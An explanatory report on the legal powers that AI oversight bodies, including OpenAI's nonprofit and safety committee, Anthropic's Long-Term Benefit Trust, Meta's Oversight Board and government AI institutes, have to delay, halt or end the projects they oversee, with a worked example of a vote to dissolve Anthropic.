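# When an AI oversight body should end the project it oversees

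## What it means for an oversight body to end a project

An AI oversight body is a board, trust, committee or agency that checks an AI project on behalf of a mission or the public. The project may be a company, a research programme, an experiment or a system already in use. Some oversight bodies sit inside the company they check, some are separate organisations under contract to it, and some belong to a government. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes six tasks a company could give such a board: advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and hearing from whistleblowers. The six tasks do not include closing the company or one of its research programmes.

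The omission is understandable, since people usually set up an oversight body hoping that the project will go ahead safely. But a body with a duty to the public may conclude that this is impossible. The body then needs to know what it would be ending and who else has to agree.

### Three outcomes

"Dissolving the project" can mean three things. The first is termination, in which the oversight body permanently ends the work but continues to exist itself, whatever happens to the organisation that did the work. For example, a university committee that shuts down one dangerous experiment and keeps reviewing the others has terminated a project without dissolving anything.

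The body may instead dissolve itself, leaving the project to go on without its oversight. Two corporate ethics boards have disappeared while their companies continued, though neither is a clear case of a board voting to dissolve itself. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. At Axon, the maker of the Taser, nine of eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues count that board as effectively discontinued. Later that year, Axon announced a new board, which comments on a limited number of products.

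The project and its oversight body may also end together, most obviously when the body has nothing else to oversee. A project leaves behind debts, staff, data and, in AI, trained models that somebody else could run. If the body disbands on the day the project stops, it cannot check what happens to them.

Strictly, dissolution is the permanent end of an organisation as a legal entity, with its assets passing to others. Neither dissolution nor termination implies the other. A company can sell its laboratory to a rival and then dissolve while the rival continues the project. It can also terminate its main project and survive for years on other business.

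Peter deLeon, who studied how public policies end, distinguished between functions, organisations, policies and programmes. Krause, Yi and Feiock (2014), in *What Happens after Program Termination*, repeat his ranking, in which programmes are the narrowest and easiest to end, and functions are the broadest and hardest to end completely. In AI, training one particular model resembles a programme, while building ever more capable models is closer to a function, which many companies and states perform at once. A single developer's oversight body can end programmes but not the function, and other developers may take up the work that its own developer gave up, which is what "replacement" means here.

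### Measures short of an ending

Oversight bodies more often have milder measures available, and from outside these can look like endings.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The next step, for a while | All other work |
| Pause | Some or all of the work, until conditions change | The organisation, its staff and the plan to resume |
| Veto of a release | The publication of one model or product | Development, including of the next model |
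| Removal of a chief executive | One person's authority | The project, under new management |
| Transfer | The old owner's control | The project, under a new owner |

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). A committee with that authority can keep a product from the public, but the company still has the model, the researchers and the money to build another. Removing a chief executive is a stronger step, but that decision normally belongs to the board of directors. Schuett and colleagues observe that most ethics boards cannot force the directors to do anything.

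Pauses are the hardest to tell apart from endings. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is a set of proposals for a single American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It recommends "tripwire capabilities", abilities dangerous enough that development or deployment must halt when a model reaches them. Any member of staff could trigger an initial halt over an imminent and extreme risk, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The halt would last until effective mitigations were in place. To restart training, the technical teams would give the board a safety case, a documented argument that restarting posed no intolerable risk. Even a halt this strong is a pause, because there is a process for resuming work. A moratorium is a pause across a whole field,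 in which scientists or governments halt a kind of research and intend to allow it again if certain conditions are met.

A pause that is never lifted ends a project in practice, but nobody has decided to end it or made arrangements for what it leaves behind.

### Legal forms

What an oversight body can end depends on its legal form and the project's. Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

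A charity is an organisation that the law ties to a purpose that benefits the public, such as science or education. It has no owners. In the United States, board members of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings for themselves. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* contrasts this rule with private companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that makes ChatGPT, is a charity of this type.

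Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of everyone its conduct materially affects. The duty is loose, since a director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The public therefore has no means of making directors put safety ahead of profit, although directors have room to do so.

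A purpose trust holds property for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court when the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has none, so the Delaware Code lets its founding document appoint an "enforcer" instead, and the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one if none is available. The purpose can be almost anything that is "not impossible of attainment". Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has a trust of this sort that can elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes it. Facebook had earlier used the same statute to set up independent oversight, which Business Law Today (2019) examined.

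### Four triggers

A project can end on a date fixed in advance, at a threshold fixed in advance, by a discretionary vote, or by an order from outside. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, which governs a flexible kind of firm that its owners run largely by contract, provides for all four. Such a firm dissolves at a time or on an event specified in the owners' agreement, on a vote of owners with more than two thirds of the interest in the profits, or on a court's decree. It can also dissolve if it has no owners left. If the agreement sets no date, the firm has "a perpetual existence" by default.

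In a discretionary vote, the people in charge decide whether to end the project when the question arises. How hard it is to end an organisation this way depends on its legal form. In a corporation with shareholders, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a majority of the whole board to propose dissolution and the holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve it. Shareholders can dissolve the corporation without the board only if they all agree. In a nonprofit corporation without voting members, a majority of the board can dissolve the organisation on its own. An oversight board that takes this nonprofit form may therefore find it far easier to dissolve itself than to dissolve the company it oversees.

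Under the same statute, selling substantially all of a corporation's assets requires the board's approval and a majority of the voting stock, much as dissolution does. Directors who can get the votes to close a company can usually also get the votes to sell it whole to a competitor, and shareholders may well prefer a sale because of the price. This is a risk for a board that wants to end a project, because the buyer could continue it.

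A project can end on a date set in advance, without anyone finding fault. A Delaware corporation's charter can set a day on which the corporation ceases to exist, even if nobody files the paperwork. A sunset clause similarly ends a law or public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Under a threshold, more generally called a stopping rule, people agree before the work starts that a certain result calls for the project to stop. They make this judgement while they have less invested in the answer, but they have to guess which results will matter. The commitment may also be weaker than it looks, because the people who made it may be able to change it. For example, the owners of a Delaware limited liability company can revoke a dissolution triggered by a date or an event, with the same vote they would need to amend the clause that triggered it, unless their agreement forbids this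 or the company has already filed its final cancellation.

An outside authority can take the decision to end a project away from the organisation running it. Delaware's Court of Chancery can dissolve a limited liability company at the request of an owner or manager when it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on the business in line with the company's agreement. The state's attorney general can ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Legislatures and regulators can also forbid the work without dissolving the organisation.

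Whatever the trigger, the organisation then winds down, settling its debts and dealing with its staff, data and assets. A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist in law for three years, or longer if the court directs, to defend lawsuits, pay creditors and dispose of its property, but not to carry on its business. It must also provide for claims that have not yet emerged but probably will. Shareholders receive what remains. These rules protect people the company owes money, but they do not deal with property that would be dangerous in a buyer's hands. A trained AI model is valuable property, and the company could sell it to the highest bidder as part of an orderly dissolution.

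### Mission and organisation

An organisation's mission is the purpose people set it up to serve. The organisation itself is the means, made up of the staff, money, premises, contracts and habits they assemble to pursue that purpose. People usually don't need to distinguish the two, because what helps one helps the other.

An organisation's mission can require it to end the project it depends on, as in this invented case. A donor sets up a foundation to test a promising heart drug, and writes into its charter that its mission is to reduce deaths from heart disease. The foundation rents a laboratory, hires sixty people and enrols patients. After two years, more patients have died on the drug than on the placebo, by a margin too wide to put down to chance. The mission now requires the foundation to stop giving people the drug and publish what it found, but the laboratory, the grants and the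 staff's careers depend on the testing continuing.

The trustees could stop the trial and either spend the remaining money on a different treatment or give it to another heart charity and close the foundation. If they only resigned, patients would go on taking the drug. The choice between a new treatment and closure depends on whether a team that knows one drug is any good at testing another, not on reverence for the mission.

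The wording of the charter matters too. If the donor had written only "to test this drug", the purpose would have ended with the trial. Under the doctrine of cy-près, courts redirect the assets of a charity in that position to a similar purpose, and the Delaware Code extends the doctrine to purpose trusts. If a trust no longer serves any purpose, the Court of Chancery must modify or terminate it and apply the property consistently with the founder's aims. The property does not go back to the founder unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

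AI developers' missions differ in the same way. OpenAI's chair states its mission in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". That is a result, which a company could in principle serve by stopping. Anthropic's charter, as quoted by Morley and colleagues, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", so developing AI is part of the purpose. Anyone who wanted to end the work in the name of that mission would probably have to argue that no responsible way of doing it was left.

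The sociologist Philip Selznick proposed expendability as a test of whether people treat an organisation as a tool. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Leadership in administration*, they do if they would discard its structure once it became less efficient. He found that in most cases a concern for self-maintenance develops over time, and people come to value the organisation for its own sake. This attachment is not always mere self-interest. A later chapter on Selznick, *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, treats organisations as both technical bodies and carriers of values, two roles that are closely intertwined. An AI laboratory with a strong safety culture might be both. Closing it would scatter people who are hard to bring together again, which an oversight body could reasonably count as a loss to the mission.

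### Four views on who should decide

People who accept that some AI projects ought to end still disagree about who should end them and how. One view is that an oversight body must be able to end the project it oversees. OpenAI's charter allows for this possibility in its stop-and-assist clause, a commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it (discussed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*). Another view is that a careful developer should carry on because others would replace it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds a related position in Anthropic's stock-market filing, which treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together. Others would set an end date in advance, because organisations rarely choose to end themselves. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons why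 government organisations last. The remaining view is that courts and public officials should decide, as they do under charity law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit under that law.

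## What today's AI oversight bodies have the legal power to end

None of the main bodies that oversee AI companies can close a company without shareholders' votes. Some can block a model's release, and some can replace the people who run the company.

The bodies differ in form. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee that reviews models before release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and the British and American governments each created an institute to test AI models. The table lists the steps each body can take without anyone else's consent. It includes Anthropic's board because the trust can act on the company only through that board.

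| Body | Delay a release | Halt a release | Stop development | Replace directors | Dissolve the company | Dissolve itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, through the committee | Yes, through the committee | Only by replacing directors | Yes | No | Probably, under the attorneys general's supervision |
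| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | No | Only by replacing directors | Yes, a majority of them | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's board of directors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Does not apply |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| British and American AI institutes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"Unclear" marks a power that depends on a document the company has not published.

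### OpenAI's committee and its parent

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) set out California's in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's, which are largely the same.

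The committee's clearest power is over releases. It can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. It has also used this authority to delay a release.

Its power over development is harder to establish. The California agreement promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment. On a broad reading, the committee can stop a dangerous training run because it is a safety matter. A narrower reading lets the committee only halt a release, so researchers may go on training the model it has held back. A contract between the nonprofit and the company and a September 2024 board resolution determine which reading is right. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026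 to publish the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for a stop to further development when a model reaches a "critical" level in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. But OpenAI can rewrite this policy, and the policy leaves the judgement to an internal advisory group. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's narrower Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, does not include this stop. OpenAI can face penalties under California's AI safety law for breaking the narrower framework.

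The Foundation's board has a slower way to stop development. It holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. If the company's board refused to end a dangerous line of research, the Foundation could replace the directors who refused, without a shareholder vote, and the new board could then give the order. The new directors' legal duties would support that decision, because the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not investors' losses. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the two.

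Almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's board. In September 2026, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Most Foundation directors who wanted to overrule the company's board would therefore be overruling a board they belong to. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that if directors who sit on both boards come to put the company first, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors becomes effectively meaningless.

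Other shareholders have some means of resisting, because a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, however. The Foundation held 26% of the common equity after the restructuring, so if votes follow equity and it opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. If the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

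Closing the company is much harder, because Delaware requires shareholders as well as the board to approve it. On the same assumption about votes, the Foundation would have 26% and need about a third of the other shares to reach a majority. Investors who bought those shares to profit from OpenAI have little reason to vote for closing it.

The Foundation can at least prevent a sale, because the company needs its written approval for any sale of material assets or "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in investment contracts usually means a merger or sale that pays investors out. If the company stopped a project, the Foundation could keep a rival from buying it and continuing it.

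The Foundation's board can also end its own oversight. Under the California agreement, that board alone decides whether to give up its special stock. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company. A majority of the board could also dissolve the Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit corporation, if it has no voting members, and its assets would go to other charitable uses. OpenAI would continue with less oversight if the board gave up the stock or dissolved the Foundation.

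### What OpenAI's nonprofit lost in 2025

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the management of its commercial company. The mission took priority over profit in every kind of decision, and the attorneys general could enforce this priority. If the nonprofit's board wanted to end a project, it could direct the company to do so without first having to appoint new directors.

OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, had rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI. The restructuring removed both protections. The nonprofit can now control AGI only through its general power to appoint directors and its approval right on safety and security.

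The limit to safety and security is important because people might want to end an AI project for other reasons. Suppose the Foundation's directors concluded that OpenAI's models were safe to use but were concentrating wealth and power in a few hands, so that AGI would not benefit all of humanity. Under the old structure, the decision would have rested on the mission alone. Under the new one, the company's directors could reply that this is not a safety question and balance the mission against investors' interests. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety and security questions from others.

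The restructuring also changed what the Foundation would lose by ending the project. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026. Closing OpenAI would destroy much of this wealth, which the Foundation plans to use for medical research and other charitable work. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

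OpenAI's restructuring left its nonprofit with less power to end a project than it had before, but the result is far better for the public than what OpenAI proposed in December 2024. Under that proposal, the nonprofit would have run charitable programmes in health care, education and science, with no more control over the company than a minority shareholder has. The attorneys general prevented this. They also had the company adopt OpenAI's Charter, including its stop-and-assist clause, although Not For Private Gain notes that the clause would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

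The agreements may not last. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the attorneys general rely on OpenAI to keep its commitments and can go to court if it does not. But California and OpenAI can end their agreement whenever both consent in writing. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. One critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) expects the company to ask the attorneys general for changes if its structure lowers the share price.

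### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of stock

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before such a sale, describes five classes of stock, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
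| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The "general vote" covers the matters that a company puts to its stockholders as a whole, such as a merger, and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Founders also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. (OpenAI also has a Class N, but there it is the stock through which the nonprofit appoints directors. Anthropic's Class N carries almost no votes.)

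*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust may not be entirely free to fill it. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit.

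The trust's power is limited to choosing directors. It has no part in the general vote, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 rules out any authority for the trustees over day-to-day management or strategy. The original 2023 design required the company to notify the trust of certain major actions, but this notice did not give the trust a veto. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trustees cannot hold back a model they think is too dangerous to release. The trustees can advise the directors and, if the directors disagree, replace them.

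Anthropic's trustees also cannot give the directors orders. The directors owe their duties to the company, so a director the trust elected could hear the trustees' case for closure and reject it in good faith.

### A worked example: the board votes to close Anthropic

Suppose the trust has elected four directors, and after seeing the results of a safety evaluation, they conclude that Anthropic cannot develop its next models responsibly and should close.

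The first step under Delaware's dissolution statute is a resolution by a majority of the whole board, and Delaware lawyers ordinarily count vacant seats towards the total. With seven seats, a majority is four votes, so the four trust-elected directors can together pass the resolution even if the other three oppose it.

A trust that wanted to be able to close the company without other directors' votes would have to keep all its seats full, because a single vacancy would leave its directors one vote short of a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) used the company's certificate of incorporation and public announcements to find that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026. Those directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three on the board were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president,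 and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. At least one of these three would have had to vote for a resolution to dissolve the company for it to pass. On ordinary business, the certificate let the chief executive break a tie.

The resolution then needs the approval of stockholders who hold a majority of the voting stock. If the charter gives some shares more votes than others, Delaware law measures that majority by votes rather than by number of shares. The trust elected the board that proposed the resolution, but it has no vote at this stage. The outcome depends on the founders' single Class F share.

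The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, and at least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast it. Four founders can therefore pass or block a closure resolution even if all the other stockholders vote the opposite way.

The founders might also fail to reach a majority on how to vote, in which case the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportion as the ordinary shares. Suppose three founders favour closure, three oppose it and one abstains, while the ordinary shares vote 60% to 40% in favour. The founders' 50.1% splits the same way, so if every share votes, closure wins with 60% of the total. The public stockholders then decide the outcome, along with the founders and employees who own ordinary shares.

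The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. Holders of ordinary shares would then decide whether to approve a closure. They would compare the market price of their shares, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, with whatever their company had left after paying its debts.

Anthropic might have very little left. It has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the cash Anthropic already had at $131 billion. Suppliers might not be able to claim the full amount, since they could rent the capacity to somebody else and the contracts may limit what Anthropic owes if it cancels. But creditors would be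 paid before stockholders, and they could ask a court to stop the directors from destroying the models instead of selling them.

The founders cannot close Anthropic alone either. They control the general vote, but closing the company without the board's approval would take a unanimous vote of the stockholders, which is practically impossible once the public owns shares. Closing it therefore takes support from both the founders and at least one of the directors whom the trust elects.

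It is much easier for the directors to stop the work and leave the company in existence. A board can ordinarily order management to end a training run or abandon a whole line of research without a stockholder vote. The founders could not use their stockholder votes to undo the decision, because normally only the trust can remove the directors it elects. Anthropic could still study and serve its existing models.

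A stockholder with a large enough stake might sue, arguing that a company whose purpose is to develop advanced AI cannot stop developing it. The directors could reply that the stated purpose includes the word "responsibly", and Delaware's loose standard for public benefit corporations would help them.

A board that stopped development would also face practical resistance, since executives could resign and researchers could take their knowledge to a competitor. Legally, though, the trust's directors are much closer to being able to end Anthropic's main project than to being able to end the company. The founders' best legal response to a halt would be to change the trust.

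### Who can change or remove the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree on most changes to it with either the board or the stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would increase as the trust gained the right to elect more directors.

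The often-quoted 85% threshold may be correct for an earlier text, but it is not a safe description of the rule today. The announcement contains no number. A 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported voting thresholds from the certificate that its author had obtained from the State of Delaware, but Anthropic has since replaced that certificate. In the version that the company adopted shortly before the share sale, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust. That version let Anthropic convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to remove the trust without its consent must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

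The power to override the trust may also have moved to different people. In June 2026, before the share sale, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 in October, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. That would explain the purpose of the employees' Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company, hold stock without general votes. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to overrule the trust are now those who build the models, rather than the outside investors critics first worried about.

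This matters most for an order to stop development. The founders can block a dissolution by voting against it, but to reverse an order to stop training they would have to win over a majority of the board, or join with the employees against the trust. Employees whose savings are in Anthropic's shares might support the founders, but others joined because of the company's stated concern for safety and might side with the trustees.

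### Is the trust too weak?

Anthropic presents its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a reason to expect the company to put safety and shared benefit ahead of profit. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It adds that the company has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders strongly opposed. The 2024 post on the certificate reports nothing worse than expected and calls this slightly reassuring, but says that every earlier concern still stands in some form.

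Even if nobody could overrule the trust, Mowshowitz would still object that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be excellent judges of how to run an institution under pressure, but it is unclear whether they would look for directors prepared to shut down the company's main work.

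Stockholders have reason to want a safeguard against the trustees, who choose their own successors, can serve indefinitely and have no money at stake. If the trustees became careless, or fell under the influence of a competitor or a government, they could hand control of the company to bad directors year after year. Anthropic's defence in 2023 was that the trust was an experiment, and that people rarely get such a design right at the first attempt. If nobody could correct a provision, its mistakes would also be permanent.

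A high threshold seems a fair compromise for most disputes. If the trust elected a mediocre director, stockholders with different interests would rarely unite against the trust, so the trustees would keep their independence. But the threshold protects the trust least if it orders the company to end its main project, because almost everyone with a financial stake would have the same reason to object at once. Anthropic could meet part of the criticism by publishing the trust agreement, which would let the trustees' supporters and opponents see how many votes the threshold requires.

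Even so, a paper that Fortune discussed in June 2026 argued that Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's but does not resolve the tension between mission and money. The comparison is less one-sided on the power to end a project. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release itself, a veto over a sale, and attorneys general who can go to court. Anthropic's trustees have none of these, but they are separate people from the directors they elect, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit directors mostly elect themselves.

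### Bodies that can only rule or advise

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, including some that users made with AI. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but the board can only make recommendations on wider policy. It has no authority over whether Meta trains or releases a model, and it does not choose Meta's directors.

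Meta's Oversight Board is better protected against abolition than most company committees. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, created a Delaware trust and committed $130 million to it. The trust funds the board through a separate company. Changing the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. The charter gives the members no power to dissolve the board. If the trust could no longer serve its purpose, the Court of Chancery would decide the trust's future.

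The board still depends on Meta's money. In 2022, Meta added $150 million to the trust that pays the board's staff. If the company declined to contribute again, the board could run out of money without anyone amending its charter or publicly deciding to close it.

Government institutes have even less protection. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of a government department, to test models and advise ministers. Developers gave it access to their models voluntarily. It could report that a model was dangerous, but it was not a regulator and could not forbid a company to release the model. Ministers set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, and in February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus without one. They could close it in the same way.

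The Commerce Department set up the American institute in 2023, in a similar position inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025, under a new president, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The institute's staff had no power to prevent the change, and Congress did not have to vote on it.

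## The view that a body must be able to end the project it oversees

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Before the reinstatement, the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Helen Toner, a director, answered that a collapse would be consistent with the mission. This account comes from the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records sworn testimony given in October 2025 by an OpenAI co-founder who had wanted Altman dismissed. Sutskever recalled that Toner put the point even more directly.

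Toner later explained the remark to the Wall Street Journal. She said a company lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down, and that she would breach her legal duties unless she resigned at once (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She reasoned that OpenAI's for-profit arm was not "by definition" necessary to the nonprofit's mission, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*.

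Toner said the board had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI and did not want to slow its work. She was not proposing to close the organisation, but she argued that the threat of collapse was not enough to determine what the directors should do. People who believe an oversight body must be able to end its project start from the same principle.

### From the mission to an ending

The argument starts with a mission defined by an outcome, as OpenAI's is. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said this had been its only mission since 2015. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", which Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in an open letter to the attorneys general. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also committed to considering the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the outcome.

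If the mission is an outcome, the company is a means to it and should close if it makes that outcome less likely. An oversight body that could never reach this conclusion would in effect be protecting the company rather than the mission.

People can accept all of this and still disagree about a particular case. Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 he definitely did not think it would. The Charter gives some support to his caution, because it commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A director could therefore see the company as only a means to the mission and still think the mission needs it. Closing the company would also have to be better than repairing it, for example by changing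 its management.

The argument is weaker if the people running the project can rewrite the mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured. A director would find it harder to justify closing an unsafe project by citing a mission that no longer mentioned safety.

The lawyer's warning to Toner raises the question of whether directors may legally accept a collapse. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission. He said that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying him, but this part of his testimony is ordinary nonprofit law, and it supports Toner's position.

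The law also partly supports the lawyer's position. Not For Private Gain's letter cites a 1991 Delaware ruling that people who control a charitable foundation have a special duty to advance its goals "and protect its assets". OpenAI's commercial arm was the nonprofit's main asset, so directors who let it collapse would have needed good evidence that the mission required doing so. But the prospect of collapse did not oblige them to resign.

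### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI's Charter says the company would give up its own attempt to build AGI if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first. OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The stated reason is that a race late in development could leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

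Among other gaps, the clause doesn't say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned. If OpenAI's leaders think no rival qualifies, the clause can never apply. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general ask whether OpenAI held that view.

The trigger is also easy to dispute. Suppose OpenAI's directors think a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. That passes the Charter's example threshold. But if managers put OpenAI's own chance at 70%, they can argue that the rival will not build it "before we do". The rival could argue the same about OpenAI, so both companies might carry on.

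OpenAI has not specified what assistance would involve. *Not For Private Gain* suggests that OpenAI could offer computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. It is unclear whether OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT in the meantime. Shareholders would probably have to approve any transfer of substantially all of its assets.

The clause also covers less than Toner's principle, because it applies only when a careful rival is close to AGI. If OpenAI's work became dangerous and there were no such rival, the clause would not require OpenAI to do anything.

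OpenAI's board discussed a merger with its rival Anthropic in November 2023. Toner testified that this was "an option worth considering", according to Field and Lopatto (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Sutskever said Anthropic was initially excited by the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Toner described the merger as one of several difficult options during a leadership crisis, not as a response to a finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

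### Does OpenAI still stand by the clause?

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as an important safeguard, listing it with a cap on investors' returns among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap, but the clause formally remained in place after the 2025 restructuring.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles for OpenAI's work and left out the Charter's clause. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This describes a joint pause, after which OpenAI resumes its work, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing altogether. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

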